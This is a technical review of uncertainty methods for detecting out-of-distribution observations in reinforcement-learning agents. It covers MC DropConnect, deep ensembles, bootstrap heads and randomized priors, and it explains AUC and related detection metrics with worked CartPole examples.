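*DropConnect is effective in modeling uncertainty of Bayesian deep networks* (Mobiny, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) provides the main support for using DropConnect to measure uncertainty. It extends Gal and Ghahramani's variational argument from dropping units to dropping weights, and finds that training with DropConnect and weight decay approximates Bayesian inference. As with dropout, one problem is that the approximation's divergence from a continuous posterior is infinite.

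Their experiments compared MC DropConnect with MC dropout on five image datasets, using a drop rate of 0.5. They used 100 passes for the two classification datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). On the other three, the network labeled every pixel of a street scene (CamVid and CityScapes) or an abdominal CT scan (CT-Organ).

For image classifiers, MC DropConnect can measure uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If an image is ambiguous and every forward pass gives two classes a probability of one half, the mutual information is zero because the predictions are identical. With two classes, mutual information is highest when half the passes give one class a probability of one and the other half give the other class a probability of one. Detectors for DQN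 agents use the variance of the Q-values instead, because Q-values are not probabilities.

Mobiny and colleagues rescaled the uncertainties on each dataset to run from 0 to 1 and flagged predictions whose uncertainty was above a threshold. They varied the threshold across that range and computed the area under two curves. The first curve plots the share of wrong predictions that were flagged. The second plots the share of all predictions that were either wrong and flagged or right and unflagged.

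| Dataset | Wrong predictions flagged (%): dropout | DropConnect | Right decisions overall (%): dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31.24 | 41.67 | 97.48 | 98.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.24 | 40.29 | 82.89 | 87.27 |
| CamVid | 17.23 | 21.63 | 80.18 | 82.78 |
| CityScapes | 6.12 | 9.61 | 84.89 | 85.57 |
| CT-Organ | 10.81 | 6.69 | 91.51 | 92.59 |

DropConnect did better than dropout in nine of the ten comparisons. Its classification error was also slightly lower, at 0.57% against 0.77% on MNIST and 10.15% against 10.57% on CIFAR-10, and it needed fewer passes. On CIFAR-10, its error came within one standard deviation of its best value after 18 passes, compared with 54 for dropout. Part of the reason may be that errors cancel inside the network, as in the example of the 64 hidden units.

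These percentages don't measure OOD detection. The area under the first curve equals the average rescaled uncertainty of the wrong predictions, so 41.67% means that wrong answers on MNIST averaged about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most extreme predictions set the ends of that scale, so a few outliers can change the figure without changing how the images rank. The AUC used to evaluate OOD detectors depends only on the ranking. Mobiny and colleagues also tested their MNIST networks on rotated digits and on digits with added backgrounds, which they regarded as out-of-distribution, but they reported example predictions rather than detection scores.

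The comparison may also have been unfair to dropout. Equal drop rates do not mean equal noise, and the paper mentions earlier evidence that dropout after every layer regularizes a network too heavily. A lower rate might have improved dropout's results. The table of results gives a single figure for each method, without the variation between training runs, so it is hard to judge a difference as small as the one between 38.24% and 40.29%.

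The results for rare objects are more encouraging for OOD detection. In the street scenes, uncertainty was significantly higher for classes that seldom appeared in the training data, such as poles and signs, which is what the second of the four assumptions requires. However, it was also high at the edges of objects and for classes that look alike, such as cars and trucks, even though these can be entirely familiar from training.

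In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) more recently benchmarked OOD detection directly, comparing a range of uncertainty methods on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On images far from the training data, deep ensembles and a method called CreRL, among others, clearly outperformed a single ordinary network. The authors do not mention DropConnect when discussing these results.

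### Does more data reduce the spread?

The objection that dropout's spread need not shrink as data accumulate also applies to DropConnect. The two methods are identical when there is one weight and one output, so the earlier example of a unit whose spread never shrinks covers both. Osband and colleagues' argument about duplicated data also applies to larger DropConnect networks, because the masks keep removing weights at the same rate.

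The obvious remedy is to learn the drop rate. Mobiny and colleagues used a fixed rate and suggested learning it as future work. Concrete Dropout's smooth approximation of the on-off mask would work as easily for single weights as for units, but it would bring the same practical difficulties in a Q-network.

In simple regression problems, *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) found that dropout sometimes gave lower uncertainty away from the training data than on it, while two Bayesian reference methods gave higher uncertainty there. For a single linear output, DropConnect has the same variance as dropout, so it could avoid this problem only through its effect on training or on the earlier layers.

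### Tests on reinforcement-learning agents

Mobiny and colleagues left regression to future work. Learning Q-values is regression, on targets that shift as the agent learns, so applying MC DropConnect to a DQN agent goes beyond what they tested. They also recommended adding DropConnect layers to networks trained without them, then fine-tuning. This would be convenient for an agent that is already trained, but they did not test it on one.

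Few studies have tested MC DropConnect on reinforcement learning agents. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used it with DQN on CartPole and Pong and with DDPG on Pendulum. They had trouble finding drop rates at which dropout and DropConnect agents could still learn the original tasks, and on CartPole DropConnect's detection scores varied more between trials than those of the other methods. They did not run MC dropout on Pong, so they compared the two methods directly only on CartPole and Pendulum. Bykovets and colleagues tested MC DropConnect with PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, using four passes per observation. If predictions are approximately normal, a standard deviation estimated from four passes is typically off by about 40%.

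Both studies score observations by the standard deviation of individual outputs, so neither tests whether separate masks for separate actions help. If DropConnect detects unfamiliar observations better than dropout in these experiments, something else must be the cause, perhaps the earlier layers, the drop rate or the policy the agent happened to learn.

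## Deep ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect make several predictions with altered copies of one network. A deep ensemble makes them with several networks, called members, which share a design but have separate weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using such ensembles to measure uncertainty:

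1. Give M networks different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each network on the whole dataset, in its own random order.
3. Average the M predictions.
4. Use the variation among them as a measure of uncertainty.

Bagging, an older practice, trains each ensemble member on a random resample that contains only about 63% of the distinct examples in the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging worsened their results, and that random starting weights and shuffling made the members different enough without it.

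In the regression experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each ensemble member predicts a noise variance as well as a mean, so the ensemble estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary Q-network predicts only a mean, so an ensemble of Q-networks estimates only epistemic uncertainty, from the spread of its members' predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested mean-only networks on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and these gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that also learned the noise. The missing aleatoric estimate matters less for OOD detection.

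### A five-member example

Suppose five DQN agents have learned CartPole with γ = 0.99. Each receives a familiar observation, with the pole nearly upright and the cart in the middle of the track, and an unfamiliar one, with the cart moving fast near the end of the track. The Q-values below are invented.

| Member | Familiar: left | Familiar: right | Unfamiliar: left | Unfamiliar: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
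| 1 | 95 | 97 | 40 | 62 |
| 2 | 98 | 99 | 71 | 35 |
| 3 | 96 | 98 | 22 | 50 |
| 4 | 95 | 96 | 58 | 88 |
| 5 | 96 | 100 | 34 | 15 |
| Average | 96 | 98 | 45 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 1.4 | 17.4 | 24.6 |

Pushing right has the higher average for both observations, so the scores are 1.4 for the familiar one and 24.6 for the unfamiliar one. A threshold of 5 would flag only the unfamiliar observation. All five members select pushing right for the familiar observation, but only three do for the unfamiliar one.

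A standard deviation estimated from five members is typically off by about 35%, if their predictions are roughly normally distributed. Dropout draws new masks at every step, so its errors vary between steps, but an ensemble's members are fixed, so if they happen to agree in an unfamiliar region, they will agree there every time.

### Why members differ away from the training data

Training forces the members to agree only where there are data. Consider a linear unit with two weights, trained on examples that all have the input (1, 1) and whose targets average 10. Its output at (1, 1) is w₁ + w₂, so the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays at its random starting value.

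One member's weights might start at (0.5, −0.3) and finish at (5.4, 4.6), while another's start at (−1.1, 0.4) and finish at (4.25, 5.75). Both members predict 10 at (1, 1). At (1, −1), which is not in the training data, they predict 0.8 and −1.5. Dropout gave both inputs the same spread, but if the starting weights come from a standard normal distribution, a large ensemble has a spread of 1.41 at (1, −1), which matches exact Bayesian inference for the same kind of unit.

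This result depends on the starting weights. If their standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, the spread at (1, −1) is only 0.14. Weight decay removes the spread completely, because it pulls the difference between each member's weights toward zero until all members have the same weights.

Members of a deep ensemble also differ because training can end in many different solutions that fit the data about equally well. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared such solutions on image datasets including CIFAR-10. Snapshots from a single training run gave similar predictions, as did networks made by applying dropout to a trained network. Networks trained from different random initial weights reached similar accuracy but disagreed much more about individual images. This helps explain why an ensemble of five networks can be more informative than many dropout passes. However,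 these images were of the same kind as the training data, so the result doesn't show that members disagree more on unfamiliar images.

### When members agree about unfamiliar data

Members can also agree where they have no data. In their work on randomized priors, Osband and colleagues trained small networks on eleven points between −1 and 1. The target was 5 at the rightmost point and zero at the other ten. An ordinary ensemble's predictions had almost no spread anywhere, even far outside that range. A bagged ensemble's predictions had a large spread far to the right, because some members had not seen the point with the target of 5. They still had almost no spread far to the left, because every resample contained only zeros on that side.

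CartPole may produce the same problem. Once an agent balances the pole reliably, nearly all its recent observations have Q-values close to 100. Every ensemble member can fit them by predicting about 100 for any observation, in which case the members' predictions will be similar even when the pole is about to fall.

An unfamiliar input can also resemble a familiar one. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, its members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

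*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) relates the spread to the error of the Q-values in the current environment. As with dropout, the average squared error of the individual predictions is the squared error of their average plus spread². A large spread therefore guarantees a large average squared error, but the error can also be large when the spread is small. If all five members predict about 98 and the true value is 10, the spread is close to zero and the squared error is about 7,700. The paper's method trains the members to disagree on OOD samples, so that agreement becomes better evidence of familiar dynamics. It can train them to disagree only on the kinds of samples available during training.

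### The evidence from supervised learning

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) provided much of the early evidence for ensembles under distribution shift. Its experiments used images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, distorted in 16 ways at five levels of severity. Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate on distorted images. At the more severe levels, their confidence also matched their accuracy better than that of dropout and the other methods. This advantage did not come from size alone, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its results under medium to strong distortion. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of 50.

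The results on handwritten digits were less favorable. A different Bayesian method performed best on strongly shifted digits, and most methods still made high-confidence predictions when Ovadia and colleagues replaced the digits with images from another dataset.

More recent findings are mixed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once their members are well calibrated, meaning that each member's confidence matches its accuracy. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, found that ensembling helped more under a climate-change scenario, which suggests that disagreement between members grows with the size of the shift. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that under shift, ensembles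 of graph neural networks improved on a single network by less than 1% on one dataset and less than 3% on another.

Most of these studies measure how good the predicted probabilities are, but a detector must score unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested this with a five-member ensemble trained on intensive-care records, using records of newborns as the unfamiliar data. The variance between the members' predictions was on average 2.72 times as high on the newborns, but a random newborn record scored higher than a random familiar one only 75.0% of the time. Mutual information did about as well, at 75.2%, although its average was only 2.32 times as high on the newborns. Scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs can therefore overlap considerably even when their averages differ greatly.

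### Separate or shared experience

In supervised learning, every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning agents collect their own data, so the members of an ensemble can either train separately or share experience.

Separate training is the simplest option, and researchers often train several agents with different random seeds anyway. But the agents may disagree about familiar observations. One CartPole agent might learn to stay in the middle of the track while another drifts slowly to the right, so each is trained on states that the other seldom visits. In DDPG, each value network estimates the value of its own agent's policy, so two networks can correctly assign different values to the same observation.

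*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained with ten seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks. How much their Q-values differed after training depended on the task, and disagreement between two value networks early in a single run predicted the size of this difference well (R² = 0.77). Some tasks therefore produce a high spread on familiar observations even when nothing has gone wrong.

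A single member that failed to learn can have an even larger effect. Suppose four CartPole agents value a familiar upright pole at 98, 97, 99 and 98, and the fifth, which soon drops the pole, values it at 20. The spread is about 31, higher than the 24.6 for the unfamiliar observation in the earlier example. Unfamiliar observations can then score lower than familiar ones. A later section describes an ensemble on the video game Doom that ranked them in reverse. Checking each agent's reward in the training environment would reveal a member that failed to learn, but not the ordinary differences between competent agents.

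When ensemble members share experience, they all train on the same data, which makes their disagreement easier to interpret. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell et al., 2016), the members take turns choosing the actions for a whole episode, and their experience goes into a common replay buffer. The disadvantage is that each member learns mostly from what other members did. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that this can make individual members considerably worse than agents trained alone. Neither a larger replay buffer nor a smaller ensemble reliably solved the problem.

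After training, the agent can follow one member, choose the action with the highest average Q-value, or take a majority vote. Osband, Blundell and colleagues found that voting often outperformed every individual member. But if the members trained separately, their combined policy may visit states that none of them visited alone, which raises the spread between members even in an unchanged environment. It is therefore safest to set the threshold using episodes in which the agent chooses actions as it will in deployment.

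The members' votes could also serve as a score, but they partly measure how much the choice of action matters. In the Atari experiments, members agreed at crucial moments and differed at less important ones. On CartPole, where a good agent can correct a bad push, the votes might often be split even on familiar observations.

### Separate or shared learning targets

Ensemble members that train on the same experience can still have different targets. With independent targets, member k trains its Q-value toward r + γQ_k(s′, a′), using its own estimate for the next state. Alternatively, all members can train toward a shared target, such as one based on their average estimate.

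In the five-member example, the Q-values for pushing right on the unfamiliar observation were 62, 35, 50, 88 and 15. If a familiar state always leads to this observation, with a reward of 1, members with independent targets learn values for the familiar state of about 62, 36, 51, 88 and 16, with a spread of 24.4. With a shared target based on the average, they all learn 50.5 and the spread is zero.

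As the section on dropout explained, carrying uncertainty back to earlier states helps exploration but can make a detector flag a familiar state. The flag would be a useful early warning if trouble is coming and a false alarm otherwise. However, independent targets help keep members diverse. Small initial differences can grow as each member learns from its own estimates, which Osband and colleagues suggest is one reason why members that share all their data still generalize differently.

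In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) compared shared and independent targets for ensembles in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and should avoid actions whose value is uncertain. Their agents scored each action by the ensemble's average Q-value minus a multiple of the spread. Many earlier methods also included this penalty in a shared target. They proved that, for very wide networks, sharing the target in this way can turn the penalty into a bonus, which is impossible with independent targets. The penalty became a bonus for at least one state and action in 221 of 1,000 runs of a simple simulation.

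The choice between shared and independent targets also affected performance. On tasks where a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze, shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 members, while independent targets beat the best earlier results. On easier movement tasks, a shared target equal to the members' lowest estimate worked as well as independent targets with 4 members, but with 64 members it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. These experiments did not measure OOD detection, but they are good evidence that independent targets give uncertainty estimates that are useful for choosing actions.

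### The size of the Q-values

As with dropout, the spread of an ensemble grows with the Q-values. Raising CartPole's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply the value of balancing forever by ten. If the spread also grew tenfold, a threshold of 5 would flag nearly every familiar observation. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline reinforcement learning, rescales the spread for this reason.

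One simple correction is to divide the spread by the average Q-value. In the five-member example, this gives 1.4% for the familiar observation and 49% for the unfamiliar one. The correction fails when the average is close to zero, which can happen in Pong because the agent can both gain and lose points. A dynamics ensemble predicts the next state, so it does not depend on Q-values.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) checked whether the dependence matters for a robot that could pick, place, pull and push objects. It grouped inputs by their average Q-value and found that unfamiliar inputs had about ten times the variance of familiar ones, and that their variance was similar in every group. The variance therefore needed no correction for Q-value within a skill, but each skill needed its own threshold, from 0.06 for pushing to 0.12 for placing. Choosing those thresholds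 required examples of unfamiliar inputs, which are not always available in advance.

### Bootstrap heads

Bootstrapped DQN reduces the computation an ensemble needs by sharing part of the network among its members. For Atari games, all members use the same image-processing layers, and each has its own final layers, called a head. Osband, Blundell and colleagues used ten heads, each with its own targets.

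The name comes from the statistical bootstrap, the resampling method behind bagging. Each head trains on each piece of experience with probability p, so the heads train on different data when p is below 1. On Atari, however, p made little difference, so Osband and colleagues set it to 1. All heads then trained on the same data and differed only in their starting weights and targets. Resampling had been essential in their regression experiments with noisy data, so the Atari result may not apply to environments with more randomness.

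Using ten heads increased training time by less than 20%. However, the heads receive only the output of the shared layers, which limits detection. If those layers produce the same output for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one, each head will also give the same output for both, so disagreement between the heads can't distinguish them.

### Randomized priors

Randomized priors address the problem of members that agree where they have no data. Each member's prediction becomes

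Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a),

where f_k is a trainable network, p_k is a second network whose random weights never change, and β sets the size of its contribution. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data, so the members still agree on familiar observations. Elsewhere, f_k has no reason to cancel p_k, and the different random functions keep the predictions apart.

In the linear example, weight decay made all members agree at (1, −1). With a randomized prior, weight decay acts only on f_k and does not change the random difference in p_k. If β is 1 and the prior weights come from a standard normal distribution, the spread at (1, −1) is again 1.41. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that also adding suitable random noise to each member's targets produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

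Bootstrapped DQN with randomized priors learned a harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts out hanging down and the agent earns a reward only for balancing it upright near the center. Without the priors, bootstrapped DQN never earned a positive reward. The experiment tested exploration, but the priors should also help a detector, because they preserve disagreement about states the agent has not visited. The method requires tuning β. If β is too small, the priors have little effect, and if it is too large, training takes longer to cancel them on familiar observations.

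### The cost compared with dropout

An ensemble costs more to train and store than a dropout network, but not necessarily more to run.

| | Dropout, ten passes | Five separate agents | Ten bootstrap heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks to train | 1 | 5 | 1 shared body and 10 heads |
| Experience to collect | 1× | 5× | 1× |
| Weights to store | 1× | 5× | Up to 10× |
| Work per observation | 10 passes | 5 passes | 1 pass through the body, 10 through heads |

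Bootstrap heads save time but may save little memory. In the standard Atari network, the shared layers have about 78,000 weights and a head for six actions has about 1.6 million, so ten heads need almost ten times the memory of a single network. Memory hardly matters for CartPole, because five networks with two hidden layers of 64 units take less than 100 kilobytes.

Training the members in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total computation, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured training speed on a single GPU. Relative to a single value network, training ran at 64% of the speed with 4 separate networks, 11% with 64 separate networks, and 88% with a shared network with 64 heads. But on the maze tasks, the shared network and two other substitutes that need less computation than separate networks failed with most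 settings.

Separate agents are easier to set up than dropout because they need no changes to the network or the training algorithm and no search for a dropout rate. However, the compute they require becomes a bigger obstacle as networks grow. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that training or running several large pre-trained models can take a prohibitive amount of compute, which often restricts ensembles to models of moderate size.

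Ensemble methods that use fewer resources are improving for large models. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) presents one whose members disagreed 3.4 times as much on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for a full ensemble. Another approach, distillation, trains a single network to imitate the ensemble's whole range of predictions. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, distilled networks have difficulty reproducing the rise in uncertainty on inputs far from the training data, which OOD detectors rely on.

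## Measuring detection with AUC

In the intensive-care example, the ensemble scored a random newborn's record above a random familiar one 75.0% of the time. That percentage is the ensemble's AUC, the standard measure of how well a detector ranks observations. AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate OOD detectors for images, and every paper it covers reports AUC.

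### An ROC curve from ten spreads

Suppose a detector on CartPole gives the following spreads, which are invented:

- In-distribution: 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0, 5.2
- OOD: 1.7, 3.5, 6.0, 9.4, 24.6

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD observations whose spread is at or above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same share for in-distribution observations. A threshold above 24.6 flags nothing, so both rates are zero. Each time the threshold drops past one observation's spread, either the TPR or the FPR rises by 0.2.

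| Threshold | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | OOD | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9.4 | OOD | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6.0 | OOD | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5.2 | In-distribution | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 | OOD | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.0 | In-distribution | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.7 | OOD | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 | In-distribution | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | In-distribution | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | In-distribution | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These points form the ROC curve, a staircase from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The area under it consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. The AUC is 0.2 × 4.4 = 0.88.

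Counting pairs gives the same answer. Each column belongs to one in-distribution spread, and its height is the share of OOD spreads above that one. Three OOD spreads exceed 5.2, four exceed 2.0, and all five exceed each of the other three, so the OOD spread is higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs. In general,

AUC = (pairs with the OOD score higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. They also showed that the AUC equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. This holds for any distributions of the scores. In their example, one reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting each tie as half, the reader ranked 2,642 of the 2,958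 normal-abnormal pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.893. Ties are rare among spreads, but they would be common if the score were the number of ensemble members that vote against the chosen action.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing 24.6 with 2,000 would leave it at 0.88, and the variance gives the same AUC as the standard deviation. Dropout can therefore be compared with an ensemble even if one produces much larger spreads.

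### Perfect, uninformative and reversed scores

An AUC of 1 means that every OOD observation scores higher than every in-distribution one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, but a score with an AUC of 0.5 can still carry information. For example, if every in-distribution observation has a spread of 2, while half the OOD observations have a spread of 0.1 and the other half a spread of 30, the AUC is exactly 0.5. A detector with both a lower and an upper threshold could still classify every observation correctly.

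An AUC below 0.5 means that unfamiliar observations tend to score lower than familiar ones. Near 0, the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so a detector would mostly flag familiar observations. Reversing the score turns an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9. However, the designer needs OOD examples to know that the score needs reversing, and the next change in the environment may raise the score instead of lowering it.

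### From AUC to false alarms

An AUC does not determine a false-alarm rate unless one also assumes something about the shape of the two distributions. A common assumption is that both are normal with the same variance. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, set out the resulting equations. Let in-distribution scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores mean d′ and standard deviation 1. The difference between a random OOD score and a random in-distribution one then has mean d′ and variance 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

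AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

For an AUC of 0.70, d′/√2 must be 0.524, so d′ is 0.742. To catch 95% of OOD observations, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, at 0.742 − 1.645 = −0.903. About 82% of in-distribution scores, or Φ(0.903), are also above this threshold.

The same calculation gives the other false-alarm rates below. The last column uses a threshold that 99% of in-distribution observations fall below, as in the robot-arm study.

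| AUC | d′ | False alarms at 95% detection | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 82% | 6% |
| 0.883 | 1.68 | 48% | 26% |
| 0.993 | 3.48 | 3% | 87% |

An AUC of 0.883 may look close to 0.993, but the two describe very different alarms.

Spreads cannot be negative, so they are never exactly normal. That alone does little harm, because the AUC depends only on order. The figures still hold if some increasing transformation, such as the logarithm, makes both groups normal with equal variance. Equal variance is harder to justify, since an ensemble's members may disagree wildly about some unfamiliar observations and hardly at all about others. For normal distributions with different variances, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a medical review, gives the formula

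AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the OOD scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ those of the in-distribution scores. If the OOD scores vary three times as much as the in-distribution ones, an AUC of 0.883 goes with 88% false alarms at 95% detection instead of 48%. But the detector also catches 68% of OOD observations at 1% false alarms, up from 26%. Whether the larger variance helps or hurts depends on where the threshold is.

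Real detectors can have higher or lower false-alarm rates than the equal-variance model predicts. Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently. One detector had an AUC of 0.919 on one fault, for which the model predicts a false-alarm rate of 37% at 95% detection, but the measured rate was 51%. Another had an AUC of 0.927 on a different fault, and its measured rate was 17%, compared with a predicted 34%. Both measured rates are averages over 20 episodes.

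### Choosing a threshold

The AUC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. In the example with ten spreads, the region where the detector flags more than 40% of familiar observations contributes 0.6 to the total area of 0.88. Some researchers therefore compute a partial AUC, which covers only the false-positive rates they could accept.

As Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out, even an AUC of 1 means only that at least one threshold separates the two test groups. Two detectors might both score familiar observations below 1.4, while one scores unfamiliar observations above 1.5 and the other scores them above 10. Both have an AUC of 1, but the second leaves much more room for error in setting the threshold.

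In use, a detector also needs one threshold for every kind of change. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN this way, an OOD detector for images from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). With the threshold set so that ODIN falsely flagged 5% of familiar images, it missed 4% of the images from one unfamiliar dataset (AUC 0.991) and 51% of those from another (AUC 0.899). They recommend choosing the threshold on familiar data, or on OOD data kept out of the final test, and applying it unchanged to every test set.

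### When unfamiliar observations are rare

Researchers often test detectors on similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar observations, but unfamiliar ones may be rare in practice. This doesn't affect the AUC, which is based on comparing one observation from each group, but it can greatly reduce the precision, the proportion of alarms that are correct.

The best detector in the table above catches 95% of OOD observations and falsely flags 3% of familiar ones. On a test set with 100 of each, it raises 95 correct alarms and 3 false ones, so its precision is 97%. If only 1 observation in 1,000 is OOD, its precision falls to about 3%. Among 100,000 observations, it flags 95 of the 100 OOD ones and 2,997 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so 95 of its 3,092 alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

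Unlike in this example, a running agent encounters unfamiliar observations in long sequences. A fault that changes the dynamics affects every later transition, so one alarm is enough to detect it. The number of false alarms per hour of normal operation may then be more useful than the precision. At CartPole's fifty steps per second, a false-positive rate of 3% gives 5,400 false alarms an hour. A designer could require several high scores in a row before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults.

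### Delay and the cost of errors

The AUC ignores the order in which scores arrive. Suppose that during a 300-step fault, one detector's scores are low for the first 30 steps and high for the rest, while another's are high for the first 270 steps and low for the rest. If their scores differ only in order, both detectors have the same AUC. But the first raises its alarm 30 steps (0.6 seconds) late, and the pole may have fallen by then.

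A strict threshold can also delay an alarm. Of the eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues compared, the one with the highest average AUC (0.874) took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. They had set its threshold at its highest score on held-out fault-free data. As a result, many correctly ranked scores were still below the threshold. A detector with an AUC of 0.839 and a less strict threshold took 49 steps.

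Nor does the AUC reflect what errors cost. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) raise this objection in medicine, where missing a disease and wrongly diagnosing it have different consequences. If π is the share of observations that are OOD, the average cost per observation is

π(1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) FPR × cost of a false alarm.

In the example with ten spreads, a threshold of 6.0 gives a TPR of 0.6 and no false alarms, while a threshold of 1.7 gives a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.4. If 1% of observations are OOD, the higher threshold leads to 4 misses per 1,000 observations and the lower one to 396 false alarms. With a penalty of 1 per false alarm and 10 per miss, the higher threshold has the smaller total penalty, at 40 against 396. If the penalty per miss is 1,000 instead, the lower threshold has the smaller total, at 396 against 4,000. False alarms do less harm to a robot that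 can pause safely than to a drone that has to land at every alarm.

### Other detection metrics

The FPR at 95% TPR is the share of in-distribution observations that a detector falsely flags when its threshold is set to detect 95% of OOD observations. It describes a single threshold, so it is closer than the AUC to how a detector is used in practice, although setting that threshold requires OOD examples.

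Papers disagree about which group is "positive". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and Mittag and colleagues treat OOD observations as positive, as this report does. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* treats in-distribution images as positive, so its FPR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. The two conventions give the same FPR at 95% TPR if the scores are normal with equal variance, because the ROC curve is then symmetric. *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on ROC analysis, notes that unequal variances make the curve asymmetric. In the earlier case where OOD scores vary three times as much, the same detector has an FPR at 95% TPR of 88% under one convention and 24% under the other.

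The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses precision instead of the false-positive rate. The curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the TPR, as the threshold falls. The area is often estimated by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each OOD observation. For the ten spreads, the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7, which average 0.90. If each in-distribution spread occurred 100 times instead of once, the AUC would still be 0.88, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.61.

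A random score has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of OOD observations in the test set, so values from different test sets are hard to compare. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses one OOD example for every five familiar ones, so a random score would get an AUPRC of about 0.17. Mittag and colleagues' main comparison pairs each faulty step with a fault-free one, which raises that baseline to 0.5.

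In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject, as a general rule, the common view that the AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. They show that the AUPRC can unduly favor improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. For an agent, the score could rise more when detection improves on a frequent fault than when it improves equally on a rare one. The AUPRC also depends on the share of OOD observations, which is usually unknown before deployment.

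F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With a threshold of 3, the detector in the example catches four of the five OOD observations and raises one false alarm, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. F1 also depends on the proportion of OOD observations in the test set. If a fault begins a third of the way through each episode, about two-thirds of the time steps are OOD, and a detector that flags every step also has an F1 of 0.8.

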